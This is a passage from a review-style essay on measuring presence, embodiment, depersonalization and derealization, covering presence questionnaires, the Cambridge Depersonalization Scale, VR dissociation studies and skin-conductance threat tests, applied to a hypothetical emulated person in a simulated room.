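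About half of the 20 people in the concert pilot also perceived unpleasant events that nobody had programmed. Some women felt that men in the audience were staring at them and looking away when they looked back. The researchers learned this because they had asked for a short essay instead of ratings. No presence questionnaire would have revealed this reaction, and these women might have scored very high on one.

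### A real office and a virtual copy

If a presence questionnaire works, people in a real place should score higher than people in a virtual copy of it. Usoh, Catena, Arman and Slater tested this in *Using Presence Questionnaires in Reality* (2000). Ten people searched for a box in a real office, and ten others did so in a virtual model of the same office. Immediately afterwards, everyone filled in the Witmer and Singer questionnaire and the SUS, in random order. Average scores on the Witmer and Singer questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, and the real office group scored only marginally higher on average on the SUS. Galvan Debarba, in a commentary on the debate about presence questionnaires, calls the lack of a significant difference surprising.

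With only ten people in each group, a conventional test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. But the difference between standing in an office and wearing a headset from 2000 ought to have been enormous. The scales may measure something, but it can't simply be how strongly people feel that they are in a place.

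Perhaps people judge a place against what they expected of it. Volunteers in the real office had no reason to find being there remarkable, while those in the headset may have been impressed that it worked at all. Each person saw only one office, so nothing prompted anyone to rate the real one higher than the copy. *Why we Should Rethink Our Approach to Embodiment and Presence* (Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler, 2022) cites the experiment as a sign that participants have to work out for themselves what questionnaire items mean.

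Usoh and colleagues concluded that questionnaires may be useful when everyone experiences the same type of environment, but are of doubtful use for comparing different types. A living person's physical bedroom and her emulation's simulated one are different types, so even if the two gave the same score, the staff could not infer that the rooms felt equally real. They would learn more by having the emulation rate the same simulated room before and after they reduced a delay, though she might rate it higher just because they had told her about the repair.

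### The colourfulness of yesterday

In *How Colorful Was Your Day?* (2004), Slater went further and argued that questionnaires alone could never show that presence exists. He invented the "colourfulness" of a day and asked 74 people online how colourful yesterday had been, along with other questions about the day. Galvan Debarba notes that the answers did not cluster around the middle of the scale. People also reported more colourful days if they had accomplished their tasks or woken up late. A researcher who took such correlations as evidence of validity would conclude that the quality Slater had invented was a real mental state.

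Almost none of the respondents can have thought of their day in those terms before Slater asked. He argued that a volunteer in a headset may likewise have no feeling of "being there" until the questionnaire suggests it. He thought questionnaires were still useful, but better for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

A milder reading of the result is that people took "colourful" in its ordinary metaphorical sense, to mean that the day was lively or went well. Their ratings could then be a fairly good measure of something real that Slater had mislabelled. The same could be true of presence ratings. John Waterworth, another presence researcher, observes that a reader of *Moby Dick* may say he can smell the sea when he means only that the book has engaged him. Waterworth holds that questionnaires have led researchers to take such metaphors literally, and so to confuse this kind of engagement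 with presence.

Part of the case for questionnaires predates Slater's paper. In *A Cross-Media Presence Questionnaire* (2001), Lessiter and colleagues argued that laboratories could not compare their results without a reliable and valid common measure. They developed the ITC-Sense of Presence Inventory, which more than 600 people completed after using various media. Factor analysis gave four scales: sense of physical space, engagement, ecological validity (how believable and natural the content seems) and negative effects such as nausea. This is a good answer to the complaint that presence questionnaires are carelessly made, but it doesn't answer Slater, because factor analysis only shows which answers go together, and answers about a colourful day could go together too.

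Others reply that the alternatives are no better. Galvan Debarba describes a 2016 meta-analysis in which Cummings and Bailenson included only studies that used self-reports, because they considered leaning, bodily arousal and memory test performance ambiguous signs of spatial presence. For example, a man may sway on a virtual ledge because he feels he is there, or because the moving picture upsets his balance.

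The most persuasive reply would be evidence that ratings agree with an independent measure. *A Separate Reality* describes an experiment by Ochs and colleagues (2022) in which doctors broke bad news to a virtual patient. Machine learning predicted how present the doctors said they had felt, mainly from features of their speech such as sentence length. Slater and colleagues regard such agreement as one of the best ways to show that an underlying phenomenon exists. This is stronger evidence than Slater had for colourfulness in 2004, although the differences in speech might reflect engagement in the conversation rather than presence.

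Slater's own group has tried to do without ratings. In a 2010 experiment, participants first saw a scene with the best available lighting, field of view and display, and with a virtual body that moved with them. Each participant attended either to the feeling of being there or to the feeling that events were really happening. Participants then started from a poor version of the scene and improved one feature at a time until the feeling was as strong as before. Those matching the feeling of being there chose different improvements from those matching the feeling that events were really happening. Participants didn't have to put a number on the feeling, but the experimenters still had to tell them in words which feeling to attend to.

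An emulated woman could do the same with the settings of her simulated body and room. She would have no perfect version to match, unless she relied on her memory of physical rooms, but she could show which changes made a difference to her.

### Altered questionnaires and uneven sensitivity

Much of the published evidence comes from altered versions of the scales. *Widespread yet Unreliable* (Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined 397 studies from 2003 to 2023 that used the Witmer and Singer questionnaire, the ITC inventory, or a set of scales by Nowak and Biocca. Of these, 257 (65 percent) used an altered version, usually a shortened one. Researchers who altered the Witmer and Singer questionnaire and reported how many items they kept used 15 of the 32 on average, and few said which ones. Only 89 of the 257 studies gave any reason for the changes. Only 14 checked the validity of the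 altered version, and six of those gave no details.

Kukshinov and colleagues conclude that presence questionnaires are not currently valid and reliable measures. Their data support the narrower conclusion that nobody knows how well many of the altered versions work. Of the 72 studies that reported the internal consistency of an altered scale, 63 found high consistency, defined as a Cronbach's alpha of 0.8. These 72 studies may not be typical, since researchers who find a poor alpha have less reason to report it.

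One common alteration is to remove items about sound or touch because the virtual environment does not provide them, which researchers did in 20 cases. Kukshinov and colleagues object that if sound and touch contribute to presence, their absence should lower the score. If a laboratory were checking an emulation whose simulated body could not smell or feel temperature, it might be tempted to drop the questions about those senses as irrelevant. The score would then no longer reflect what was missing.

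Even unaltered questionnaires detect only some changes in presence. Degenhard and colleagues (2025) tested four, including all three in the table, in five virtual scenes that each emphasised one dimension of presence. Each questionnaire's sensitivity depended on which dimension they varied, and participants reported feeling larger differences than the questionnaires captured. A laboratory that used only one of these questionnaires might therefore find no change in presence after a repair that the emulated person had clearly noticed.

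A newer scale links its questions to parts of the virtual reality system. In *Effects of Virtual Reality System Fidelity on Presence* (Belga, McMahan and LaViola, 2026), 50 people tried to catch a butterfly with a net in a virtual suburb, in all eight combinations of three features. They either walked or teleported. The suburb was either detailed with background noise, or cartoonish and silent. The butterfly either always flew away from them or, 60 percent of the time, vanished in a small cloud and reappeared elsewhere. The better version of each feature raised the total score. Walking raised scores on the interaction subscale, and the detailed suburb raised scores on the display subscale, but the butterfly's behaviour had no significant effect on the scenario subscale.

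This is closer to what an engineer needs, because a low score on one subscale suggests where to look for the fault. It also makes success easier, since someone who has just teleported can report that he did not walk naturally, whether or not he felt he was in a suburb. The butterfly may have made no difference for the same reason the whale made none. People seem willing to accept strange rules in a strange place, as long as nothing they know contradicts them. An emulated woman in a copy of her own street would probably be less accepting.

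### Presence and embodiment

A low presence score might also result from a fault in the body. Halbig and Latoschik (2025), in *The interwoven nature of spatial presence and virtual embodiment*, give 14 arguments that anything designed to strengthen either presence or embodiment can also affect the other. In experiments, giving people an avatar, or stroking the avatar and their real body in sync, has changed how present they felt. Widening the field of view, or using a headset instead of a less immersive display, can also strengthen the feeling that a virtual body is one's own.

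The overlap is partly due to definition, since self-location and presence both concern where a person feels herself to be. Forster and colleagues point out that self-location is relative to a body, while presence is relative to an environment. They propose an "Implied Body Framework", in which any agreement between the senses, such as seeing and feeling the same touch, implies that there is a body to receive the signals. The brain builds a representation of that body, and the person feels present wherever the representation is. On this account, presence arises from embodiment, even for someone who can't see a virtual body.

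The evidence is mixed on whether embodiment can change without presence changing too. Forster and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Gorisse and colleagues in which seeing a virtual body from the outside, instead of through its eyes, reduced ownership and self-location but had no effect on spatial presence. Halbig and Latoschik cite three later studies in which the change of perspective affected both embodiment and presence, and conclude that common questionnaires cannot clearly separate the two experiences.

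In the virtual bedroom, the late touch of the blanket might make the woman's hand seem foreign, the blanket seem fake, or both. If she scored low on both a presence scale and an ownership scale, the staff would not know from the scores whether to work on the body or the room. Halbig and Latoschik suggest that researchers replace diagrams in which one experience causes the other with a table showing how strongly each cue affects presence and embodiment. To make such a table for one emulated person, the staff could change one signal at a time and ask her about both experiences.

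### Questions that assume another room

Everything so far comes from people who had a physical room to return to. A volunteer who sees a forest in her headset still feels the laboratory floor under her feet and may hear somebody cough. These signals compete with the forest. Halbig and Latoschik list blocking them, with headsets or noise-cancelling headphones, among the system properties that strengthen presence. The emulated woman gets no such signals. She can't feel the floor of the building that houses her computer or hear the computer's fans.

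Three of the four involvement questions in the IPQ ask how aware people are of the real environment. If she took this to mean the building that houses the computer, she could truthfully answer that she was not aware of it at all, and get the highest score on all three. On a scale from 1 to 7, her average for involvement would then be at least 5.5, even if the bedroom looked to her like a film set and didn't captivate her at all. A researcher used to living volunteers would read that as strong involvement, but it would only show that she had no other surroundings to distract her.

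One SUS question is whether the sense of being in the virtual place was stronger than the sense of being elsewhere. She might choose the virtual place because she had no elsewhere, just as she might agree that a simulated body was hers because she had no other. The SUS question about images and places suits her better, because if the bedroom seemed flat and staged, she could say it was more like images she saw than a place. The IPQ item about merely perceiving pictures and Witmer and Singer's question about the delay between actions and their outcomes also suit her better, since neither requires her to think of a second place.

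The laboratory could give her a second place by letting her leave the bedroom and control a robot in a garden. Minsky coined the word "telepresence" in 1980 for the feeling of being where a remotely controlled machine is, and researchers later shortened it to "presence". While she used the robot, it would make sense again to ask whether she felt she was in the garden or the bedroom. But her answers would only show how convincing the garden was relative to the bedroom. If both seemed lifeless, she might rate the garden highly because it seemed a little less lifeless.

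Plausibility raises a different problem. For the volunteer, the events in the headset are not really happening, but when a nurse enters the virtual bedroom through an avatar and tells the woman that her brother has telephoned, the call and the conversation are both real. Asking her whether events seemed to be really happening would again mix up what she knows and what she feels. It would be better to ask whether the conversation felt as immediate as conversations used to.

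*Presence Is Reality* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2026) challenges the usual distinction between presence (the feeling of "being there" in a virtual environment) and the sense of reality (the ability to tell real things from unreal ones). This argument suits an emulated person better than a volunteer in a headset. She has no physical room to contrast with the virtual one, so the staff want to know whether the place she lives in feels real to her, which is close to what derealization scales cover. Presence and the sense of reality may still not be identical. The driver who finds his street lifeless never doubts that he is in it, so a single question about presence could miss his complaint.

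### Ratings of real places as a norm

If ordinary life doesn't get the maximum score, the staff need to know what score it does get. They could find out by asking living people about physical places. Usoh and colleagues did this in an early study, but ten people in one office are too few to establish a norm. Researchers on a European project in the early 2000s also had people describe a physical place and a virtual version of it. The descriptions were similar, but those of the virtual version had less pronounced extremes. This suggests that simulating a place might make a person's experience vary less without greatly changing the average.

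A norm for one person would need more than one rating. Before the scan, the woman could rate her kitchen, a hotel room and a hospital corridor, on good days and after nights of poor sleep. The staff would then know how much her ratings varied in physical places, and could ask the same questions about simulated versions of them. They would have to leave out words such as "virtual world" and "real environment", but this would make the questionnaire another of the altered, unvalidated scales that Kukshinov and colleagues criticise. A group of living people would therefore have to test the new wording first.

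Her use of the scale might also change. Galvan Debarba cites 1999 work by Freeman and colleagues in which prior experience affected ratings of presence. After a year in simulated rooms, she might give her bedroom a 6 because it was good for a simulated room, when a 6 would once have meant that it was like any other bedroom. The staff could ask her to compare the room with her memory of a physical one, but the result would then depend on a memory that had been through the scan.

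The timing of the questions also matters. Some researchers now put the questions inside the virtual environment, and *A Separate Reality* reports conflicting results on whether this works. Galvan Debarba describes a proposal by Baus and Bouchard to limit the interruption to one question, which a person in a headset could answer by looking at a point on a scale. The living woman should give her baseline ratings while she is still in her kitchen, to match the conditions in which her emulation would answer.

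## How are depersonalization and derealization measured?

The clinical scales for depersonalization and derealization suit the woman in the virtual bedroom better than any questionnaire about avatars or virtual places. Their items describe estrangement from one's own body and everyday surroundings, so she could answer them without a second body or room to compare. Norms also exist, because researchers have given these scales to patients and the public. But average scores among non-patients differ more than threefold between samples, and a cut-off that works in a clinic can be wrong most of the time outside it.

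### The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale

Sierra and Berrios published the best known of these scales in 2000. Each of its 29 items describes one experience, such as seeing the world as if through a veil, or having body parts that feel as if they belong to someone else. People report how often they have had the experience in the past six months, from "never" to "all the time", and how long it lasts, from "a few seconds" to "more than a week" (Ciaunica, McEllin and colleagues, 2022, *Zoomed out*). Frequency is scored from 0 to 4 and duration from 1 to 6 (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2022, *Potential Targets for Noninvasive Brain Stimulation on Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*). Each item can therefore add up to 10 points, and the total runs from 0 to 290. Researchers usually treat 70 as the cut-off for clinically significant symptoms.

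Adding frequency to duration can give similar scores to very different conditions. A man who has had all 29 experiences, but rarely and for a few seconds at a time, scores 58. A woman who has had six of them, but constantly and for weeks at a time, scores 60. Both fall below the cut-off, although constant estrangement is much more serious than rare, brief episodes. An emulated person with one specific fault in her simulated body might well have a few symptoms that never stop.

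The six-month period would also be a problem at first. If the staff gave her the scale on her third day, most of the period would fall before the scan, and she could not truthfully choose "more than a week" for anything that had begun since. The staff could ask only about the time since she woke, but then the published norms would no longer apply.

Sierra and Berrios tested the scale on 35 patients with depersonalization disorder, 22 with anxiety disorders and 20 with temporal lobe epilepsy. Braithwaite, James and colleagues (2013) report in *Fractionating the unitary notion of dissociation* that a cut-off of 70 correctly identified 75 percent of the patients with depersonalization disorder (the scale's sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 87 percent of the others (its specificity). Because only 35 patients had the disorder, the true sensitivity could easily be ten points higher or lower.

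The scale's items are highly consistent with one another. In the original research, Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 and the correlation between two halves of the scale was 0.92. Versions in other languages have had alphas of up to 0.94. These figures come from single sittings, so they don't measure how much a person's score would vary over time if nothing about her changed.

### Does the scale have two, four or five parts?

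Sierra and colleagues later divided the items into four groups: anomalous body experience, emotional numbing, anomalous recall (memories that feel remote or not quite one's own) and alienation from surroundings (derealization). These groups could help a laboratory identify which part of the woman's experience has gone wrong. The staff might check the simulated body first if she scores high only on body experience, or the room if she scores high on alienation.

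Other researchers have divided the scale differently. Zheng and colleagues cite analyses that found two, four and five factors, and chose the five-factor version, which has a separate factor for disturbances in the sense of time. Ciaunica and colleagues used only the total score because the four subscales correlated above 0.6 in their sample of 622 people, compared with 0.23 to 0.34 in earlier work. They suggest that the COVID-19 lockdowns had made people's experiences more uniform. As with the rubber hand statements, a general tendency to agree with anything odd could also explain the high correlations.

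There is some evidence that the subscales can measure different things. Braithwaite and colleagues gave the scale to 57 psychology students, 17 of whom had once had an out-of-body experience. Those 17 scored higher than the rest on alienation from surroundings, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other three subscales. This is surprising, since an out-of-body experience seems to be a disturbance of the body. But the scale has no item about seeing the world from outside one's body. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that patients with depersonalization rarely describe that. They usually say that the body feels unreal or foreign, while still feeling that they are inside it. An emulated woman who felt that she was slightly behind her own head could therefore get an unremarkable score for body experience, and the staff would have to ask her separately where she feels she is.

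### Lasting traits and momentary states

The scale has a two-item version for quick screening. One item covers feeling unreal or cut off from the world, and the other covers surroundings that seem detached, as if behind a veil. In *Predictors of Poor Mental Health Outcomes in Healthcare Workers during COVID-19*, Gritti, Bassi and colleagues (2024) asked 557 Italian healthcare workers how often each feeling had bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total of 3 or more counts as clinically significant. Gritti and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 78.9 percent and a specificity of 85.7 percent, about as good as the full scale. They also cite an alpha of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.77 with a structured interview that measured severity.

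The two-item version's alpha of 0.92 implies a correlation (*r*) of about 0.85 between the items, assuming they vary equally, in which case alpha equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*). People who reported one feeling nearly always reported the other. The two-item version can therefore suggest that something is wrong, but it can't show whether the trouble is in the woman's sense of herself or in how the room looks to her.

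The Dissociative Experiences Scale is broader. For each of its 28 items, people estimate what percentage of the time they have that experience in daily life. Many items are about gaps in memory or becoming so absorbed in something that people stop noticing their surroundings, so a daydreamer can score fairly high without ever having felt unreal. Researchers do not agree on a cut-off. In *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, a review of 300 studies, Dunalska, Lewandowska and colleagues (2026) found that studies usually set the threshold for a raised score between 20 and 30. For an emulated person, the total would be a poor guide to whether her body felt like her own, but the memory items might reveal memory gaps that the other scales don't cover.

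All these scales cover weeks or months, so none of them would show whether a repair had helped within an hour. The Clinician-Administered Dissociative States Scale (CADSS) measures dissociation in the present moment. People rate 19 items, such as whether things seem to be moving in slow motion, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Twelve items concern derealization, five depersonalization and two amnesia. An observer can rate eight more from the person's behaviour, though virtual reality researchers often leave these out. With an emulation, the observer would be watching a simulated face, and a blank expression might be a fault in the animation. The Cambridge scale also has a "here and now" version.

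Only an interview can establish a disorder. In a study seeking brain stimulation targets for depersonalization disorder, Zheng and colleagues had two senior psychiatrists diagnose each patient. They also used a structured interview for dissociative disorders and another to rule out other psychiatric conditions, and they excluded people whose symptoms were brief reactions to trauma, fatigue or drugs. An interviewer can also ask what somebody means. If the emulated woman said her room was unreal, the interviewer could find out whether it looked unreal to her or she was just stating a fact about it.

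| Measure | Period | Answers | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge scale, 29 items | Past six months | Frequency and duration, total 0 to 290 | Lasting or recurring symptoms |
| Cambridge scale, 2 items | Past two weeks | Frequency, total 0 to 6 | Recent symptoms that need a closer look |
| Dissociative Experiences Scale | Daily life in general | Percentage of the time, average 0 to 100 | A lasting tendency to dissociate in any way |
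| CADSS | Now | Intensity, 0 to 4 per item | A momentary state |
| Cambridge scale, state version | Now | Current symptoms, as a percentage | A momentary state |
| Structured interview | Present and past | A clinician's questions and judgement | A disorder |

A person can have strong dissociative symptoms for a short time without being prone to them, as most people would after two nights without sleep. Conversely, someone who has had intermittent depersonalization for years may feel normal during the test, and the CADSS would not detect it.

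### What a positive result is worth

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on people whose condition is already known. Someone who has just tested positive wants to know how likely it is that the result is right. This is the positive predictive value, the proportion of positive results that are correct, and it depends on the prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people who take the test:

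positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Dunalska and colleagues report that about 1 to 2 percent of the general public have clinically significant depersonalization or derealization. In some psychiatric groups, the figure ranges from 30 percent (war veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder) to 60 percent (people with depression). The next table shows the expected results if 10,000 people took the two-item version at each of three levels of prevalence.

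| Prevalence | Correct positives | False positives | Positives that are correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 1,416 | 5% | 21 |
| 10% | 789 | 1,287 | 38% | 211 |
| 50% | 3,945 | 715 | 85% | 1,055 |

At a prevalence of 1 percent, as in the general public, about 19 of every 20 positive results from the two questions would be false alarms. In a clinic where half of the patients had the condition, 85 percent of positive results would be correct. Negative results become less reliable as prevalence rises. Almost everyone who tests negative is free of the condition at 1 percent prevalence, but about one in five has it at 50 percent.

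Nobody knows how common depersonalization and derealization would be among emulated people, so a laboratory can't simply apply the human cut-off and interpret a positive result as a clinic would. The prevalence might also differ greatly between simulated bodies. If a company ran a hundred people in bodies without a heartbeat, nearly all of them might feel unreal, or hardly any. A laboratory would need to interview many emulated people before it could estimate the prevalence.

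The staff would at least have the history of the woman in the bedroom. If she had suffered from depersonalization for years before the scan, a positive result would probably be right. If she had never had it and the body model had caused no trouble in anyone else, a false alarm would be much more likely. Interviewing her is sensible in either case and takes little effort. Missing a real case could leave her feeling estranged from the only body she has, so it makes sense for a laboratory to set a low cut-off and accept many false alarms.

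### Norms that differ threefold

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but the norms for the full Cambridge scale suggest that they don't. Ciaunica and colleagues tested their 622 people online in April and May 2021, after all of them had spent at least a month of the previous six in lockdown, and compared the scores with earlier ones.

| Sample | Mean | Standard deviation |
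|---|---|---|
| Japanese control group (Sugiura and colleagues) | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| 300 people (Aponte-Soto and colleagues) | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| 256 residents of a small city in Virginia (Zingrone and colleagues) | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| 591 subscribers to a parapsychology newsletter (Zingrone and colleagues) | 37.2 | 14.2 |
| 622 people after lockdown (Ciaunica and colleagues) | 49.3 | 35.9 |

A score of 70 is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in Aponte-Soto's sample, but only 0.6 above it in the lockdown sample. Six of Aponte-Soto's 300 people (2 percent) scored 70 or more, compared with 24 percent of the lockdown sample. The lockdown scores were also very uneven, with half of the people scoring 41 or less and one scoring 244.

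These figures put limits on the cut-off's specificity. Even if none of Aponte-Soto's six high scorers had a disorder, the cut-off was right for 98 percent of the healthy people in that sample. If 2 percent of the lockdown sample had a disorder and all of them scored above 70, then about 22 percent of the others did too, so the specificity was about 78 percent. Sierra and Berrios's figure of 87 percent comes from patients with anxiety or epilepsy, who have more odd experiences than most people. The cut-off may therefore wrongly pick out anything from one healthy person in fifty to more than one in five, depending on who they are and what they have been living through.

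It is also possible that lockdown made many more people ill, in which case fewer of the high scores were false alarms. We can't tell from these data, because nobody had tested the same people before the pandemic and everyone in the analysis had been through a lockdown, so there was no comparison group. The participants came from an online platform for paid research and may differ from the residents of a small city. People who played more computer games and had more online meetings tended to score higher, but the correlations were very weak (0.10 and 0.08), and people who already feel detached may prefer to stay indoors with a screen.

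People in lockdown may be a better comparison for a newly woken emulation than people in ordinary life. Her visitors reach her through a computer, she seldom leaves one room, and her life has just changed completely. A score of 50 would be far above the pre-pandemic averages for the general public but typical of people in 2021, so the staff would have no good reason to blame her simulated body.

The meaning of the answers can also shift. Gritti and colleagues wanted to combine depersonalization, anxiety, depression and bodily symptoms into one index for two groups of Italian healthcare workers, one surveyed in April 2020 and the other in June 2021. Their test for measurement invariance failed, so they had to build a separate index for each year. The woman's circumstances before and after the scan would differ much more than those of the two groups did.

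### Why a high score is not a diagnosis

Ordinary stress can cause symptoms in many people. Dunalska and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47.3 percent of 203 students reported at least one moderate depersonalization symptom after an oral exam. In another study, 49 of 61 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia had felt depersonalized or derealized during panic. Tiredness and travel to new places can also cause symptoms, according to Ciaunica and colleagues. Nearly all of these symptoms pass without treatment.

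Before diagnosing depersonalization-derealization disorder, a clinician has to establish that the feelings persist or recur, that they cause distress or impairment, and that nothing else explains them. The Cambridge scale covers persistence reasonably well but doesn't rate distress. A man who no longer feels his pulse and finds that restful might therefore score above 70 and need no help, while a woman who scores 60 for six unbroken symptoms might need it badly.

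### Dissociation before and after virtual reality

Virtual reality experiments come closest to testing whether a simulated body can cause these symptoms. Brown University VR Wiki's *VR and Reality Dissociation* describes an early experiment by Aardema and colleagues (2010), in which 30 people reported more dissociative experiences and felt less present in the physical world after using virtual reality.

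A stronger disturbance of the body has a clear immediate effect. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, Van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues (2018) tested 25 visitors at a museum's science open day. Each visitor sat on a swivel chair and wore a headset showing live video from a camera about three metres in front, so they saw themselves from the outside. One experimenter touched a spot below the camera while another touched the visitor's shoulder. An experimenter behind the camera then copied the visitor's arm movements, and afterwards somebody threw a ball at the camera and asked the visitor to catch it. The exercises lasted at most five minutes.

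CADSS scores rose significantly. The researchers used a test that ranks people by the size of their change, and the rises made up at least 91 percent of the total of the ranks. That corresponds to a rank-biserial correlation, a measure of effect size with a maximum of 1, of at least 0.83. So nearly everyone's score went up, though the statistic doesn't show by how much. The items that most often went from "not at all" to a higher rating were about slow motion, seeing things from outside the body, feeling disconnected from the body, and a changed sense of the body.

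There was no control group, and one of those items nearly describes the apparatus. After five minutes of looking at himself from three metres away, a visitor may agree that he was looking at things from outside his body even if he felt no detachment. The rise in the feeling of disconnection is harder to explain this way, but the visitors may have guessed what the experiment was for.

The best experiment so far is a randomised trial by Peckmann and colleagues, which Dolan (2022) describes in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*. In the trial, 80 healthy people played the fantasy game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. They filled in the German state version of the Cambridge scale just before and just after playing, and again a day and a week later. Scores tended to rise in both groups but rose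 more in the headset group. Niclas Braun, one of the researchers, described the symptoms as mild, below clinical levels and evident only directly after playing.

Because the comparison group played the same game, the story and the excitement can't explain the difference between the groups. But with about 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a lasting difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. The sessions also lasted only half an hour, and VR Room (2022) points out that nobody knows what would happen to someone who played for two, four or eight hours at a stretch, day after day.

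Effects may last somewhat longer than the trial suggests. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, Gott, Bovy and colleagues (2020) gave 13 people twelve 45-minute sessions, and several described mild to moderate dissociation that usually lasted an hour or two. But the researchers did not measure the dissociation with a scale, and the training did a lot to encourage it. In one scenario, clocks ran backwards and café customers turned into mannequins. Participants also agreed to ask themselves five to ten times a day whether they were dreaming.

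Only surveys cover longer periods. In *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023) surveyed 754 users and found no linear relationship between their symptoms and the time they had spent in virtual reality over six months. Symptoms were more common among newer users, people who had longer sessions and people who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs. Experienced users may have fewer symptoms because people get used to the headset, or because those who feel unwell give it up and so are not surveyed. The finding about embodiment suggests that a convincing virtual body does not protect against feeling unreal afterwards and may make it more likely.

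Lundin, Yeap and Menkes (2023), in *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry*, reviewed 73 trials of treatments that used headsets and found that 45 did not mention adverse effects. They suggest adding the CADSS to future trials. Researchers would need to give it both before and after participants use the headset. Schlesselmann, Pijnenborg and colleagues (2025), in *Feature binding and detachment in psychosis*, gave it only after participants walked through a virtual shopping mall. On the 17 items about depersonalization and derealization, 24 patients with psychotic disorders averaged 14.0 out of 68, and 23 people from the general public averaged 9.1. Without earlier scores, we can't tell how much the virtual walk contributed to either average.

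Some of what the participants reported after taking the headset off may have come from the contrast between the virtual environment and their ordinary surroundings, much as solid ground seems to sway after a day on a boat. An emulated woman might not experience that contrast, but she would have no break from the faults in her simulated body.

### "Virtual depersonalization disorder"

In *Body-technology interfaces*, the psychiatrists Ricci, Martinotti and Chiappini (2026) propose that long or intense experience of a virtual body could cause a distinct condition, "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people feel lastingly estranged from their physical bodies. They describe people whose own bodies felt less real than their avatars, who found the physical world dull by comparison, or who felt a persistent gap between intending a movement and making it.

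Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports the proposal. The evidence consists of theory, case reports of symptoms after intensive gaming, and experiments such as Aardema's in which the effects soon passed. They state that no empirical evidence shows that virtual reality causes distinctive, lasting disorders. The condition has no validated diagnostic criteria, and its prevalence is unknown. They use the word "disorder" provisionally, and would count the symptoms as clinically relevant only if they outlasted the session and came with features such as marked distress or serious impairment. Case reports also can't show whether the games caused the symptoms or attracted people who already felt detached.

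The proposed condition would not fit an emulated person well, because it requires a physical body to return to. If her symptoms lasted and distressed her, the existing diagnosis of depersonalization-derealization disorder would describe them adequately without implying that the simulated body caused them.

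## What does a reaction to a threatened virtual body show?

Questionnaires and clinical scales depend on what people say about themselves, so some researchers instead threaten a false hand or a virtual body and measure how much the participant sweats. If a man's palms become damp as he watches a knife move towards a mannequin's stomach, he may feel that the stomach is his. Groups often sweat more, on average, when they feel that the threatened body is theirs. But sweating indicates arousal, which has many causes, and one person's response is a poor guide to whether that person feels that a body is their own.

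### From the knife to the sweat glands

The reaction starts when the participant sees the knife and recognises it as dangerous. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025) notes that this depends on prior knowledge of sharp objects, which laboratory mice may not have. The participant must also care about what the knife is about to hit. The brain then activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action and stimulates the sweat glands. Because sweat conducts electricity, the skin's conductance rises for a few seconds. A pair of electrodes, often on the fingers, measures the change.

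The test assumes that people react more strongly to a threat to an artificial hand if they feel that the hand is theirs. *Measuring embodiment* (2022), a review of methods for artificial limbs, states this assumption explicitly. But ownership is only one influence on the reaction. A surgeon who handles blades every day may stay calm even though the arm feels like hers, and someone who hates knives may sweat when one appears in a film. Depersonalization may also dull the reaction, whether or not the arm feels like the person's own.

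An emulated woman could show no measurable reaction for more reasons than a biological participant could, even if the virtual arm felt entirely hers. She would have a skin conductance response only if the engineers had modelled her sweat glands and the nerves that control them. She might also know that the staff could repair a simulated arm in a second, and so see no danger in the knife.

### Scoring a rise in conductance

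Skin conductance drifts constantly, so researchers must separate the response to the knife from the background. Tacikowski and Ehrsson (2025), in *Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation*, took the highest value in the six seconds after each threat and subtracted the lowest. If conductance rose from 5.0 to 5.4 microsiemens, the amplitude would be 0.4. They then took the square root (0.63 in this example), which keeps a few very large responses from dominating the average.

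Other teams score the response differently. In *Challenging the Boundaries of the Physical Self*, Grechuta, De La Torre Costa and colleagues (2021) counted the separate responses that passed a threshold in the seconds after the threat, but otherwise ignored their size. Someone with one huge response would score high on the first method and low on this one.

In *Temporal visuomotor synchrony induces embodiment towards an avatar* (2023), Hapuarachchi, Ishimoto and colleagues scored each reaction by taking the highest value in the five seconds after the knife appeared and subtracting the average of the two seconds before. All 24 participants had a positive score in three of the four conditions. This is weaker evidence of a reaction to the knife than it seems, because the highest point of a fluctuating signal is usually above its earlier average even when no knife appears.

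None of these scores shows whether the arousal was pleasant or unpleasant. Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010) make this point about skin conductance in *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality*. A man who found the knife thrilling could have the same score as one who found it terrifying.

### Rubber hands, a mannequin and a green box

Armel and Ramachandran used the test on the rubber hand illusion in 2003. *Body ownership and response to threat* reports that participants had a strong skin conductance response when the experimenters "injured" the rubber hand after synchronous stroking. According to Slater and colleagues, Armel and Ramachandran also reported that the illusion worked with a table in place of the rubber hand. Few people can have felt that a table was part of their body the way a hand is, so this result raised doubts about what the experiment was measuring.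 Tsakiris and Haggard later failed to produce the illusion with a wooden stick.

In 2007, Ehrsson and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while threatening a rubber hand. *From rubber hands to neuroprosthetics* (Castro, Lenggenhager and colleagues, 2023) reports that the threat activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, areas that respond in anxiety. This activity was stronger the more people felt that the rubber hand was theirs, and it could be about as strong as when the real hand was threatened. This is good evidence that ownership can affect how the brain appraises a threat, before any sweating starts.

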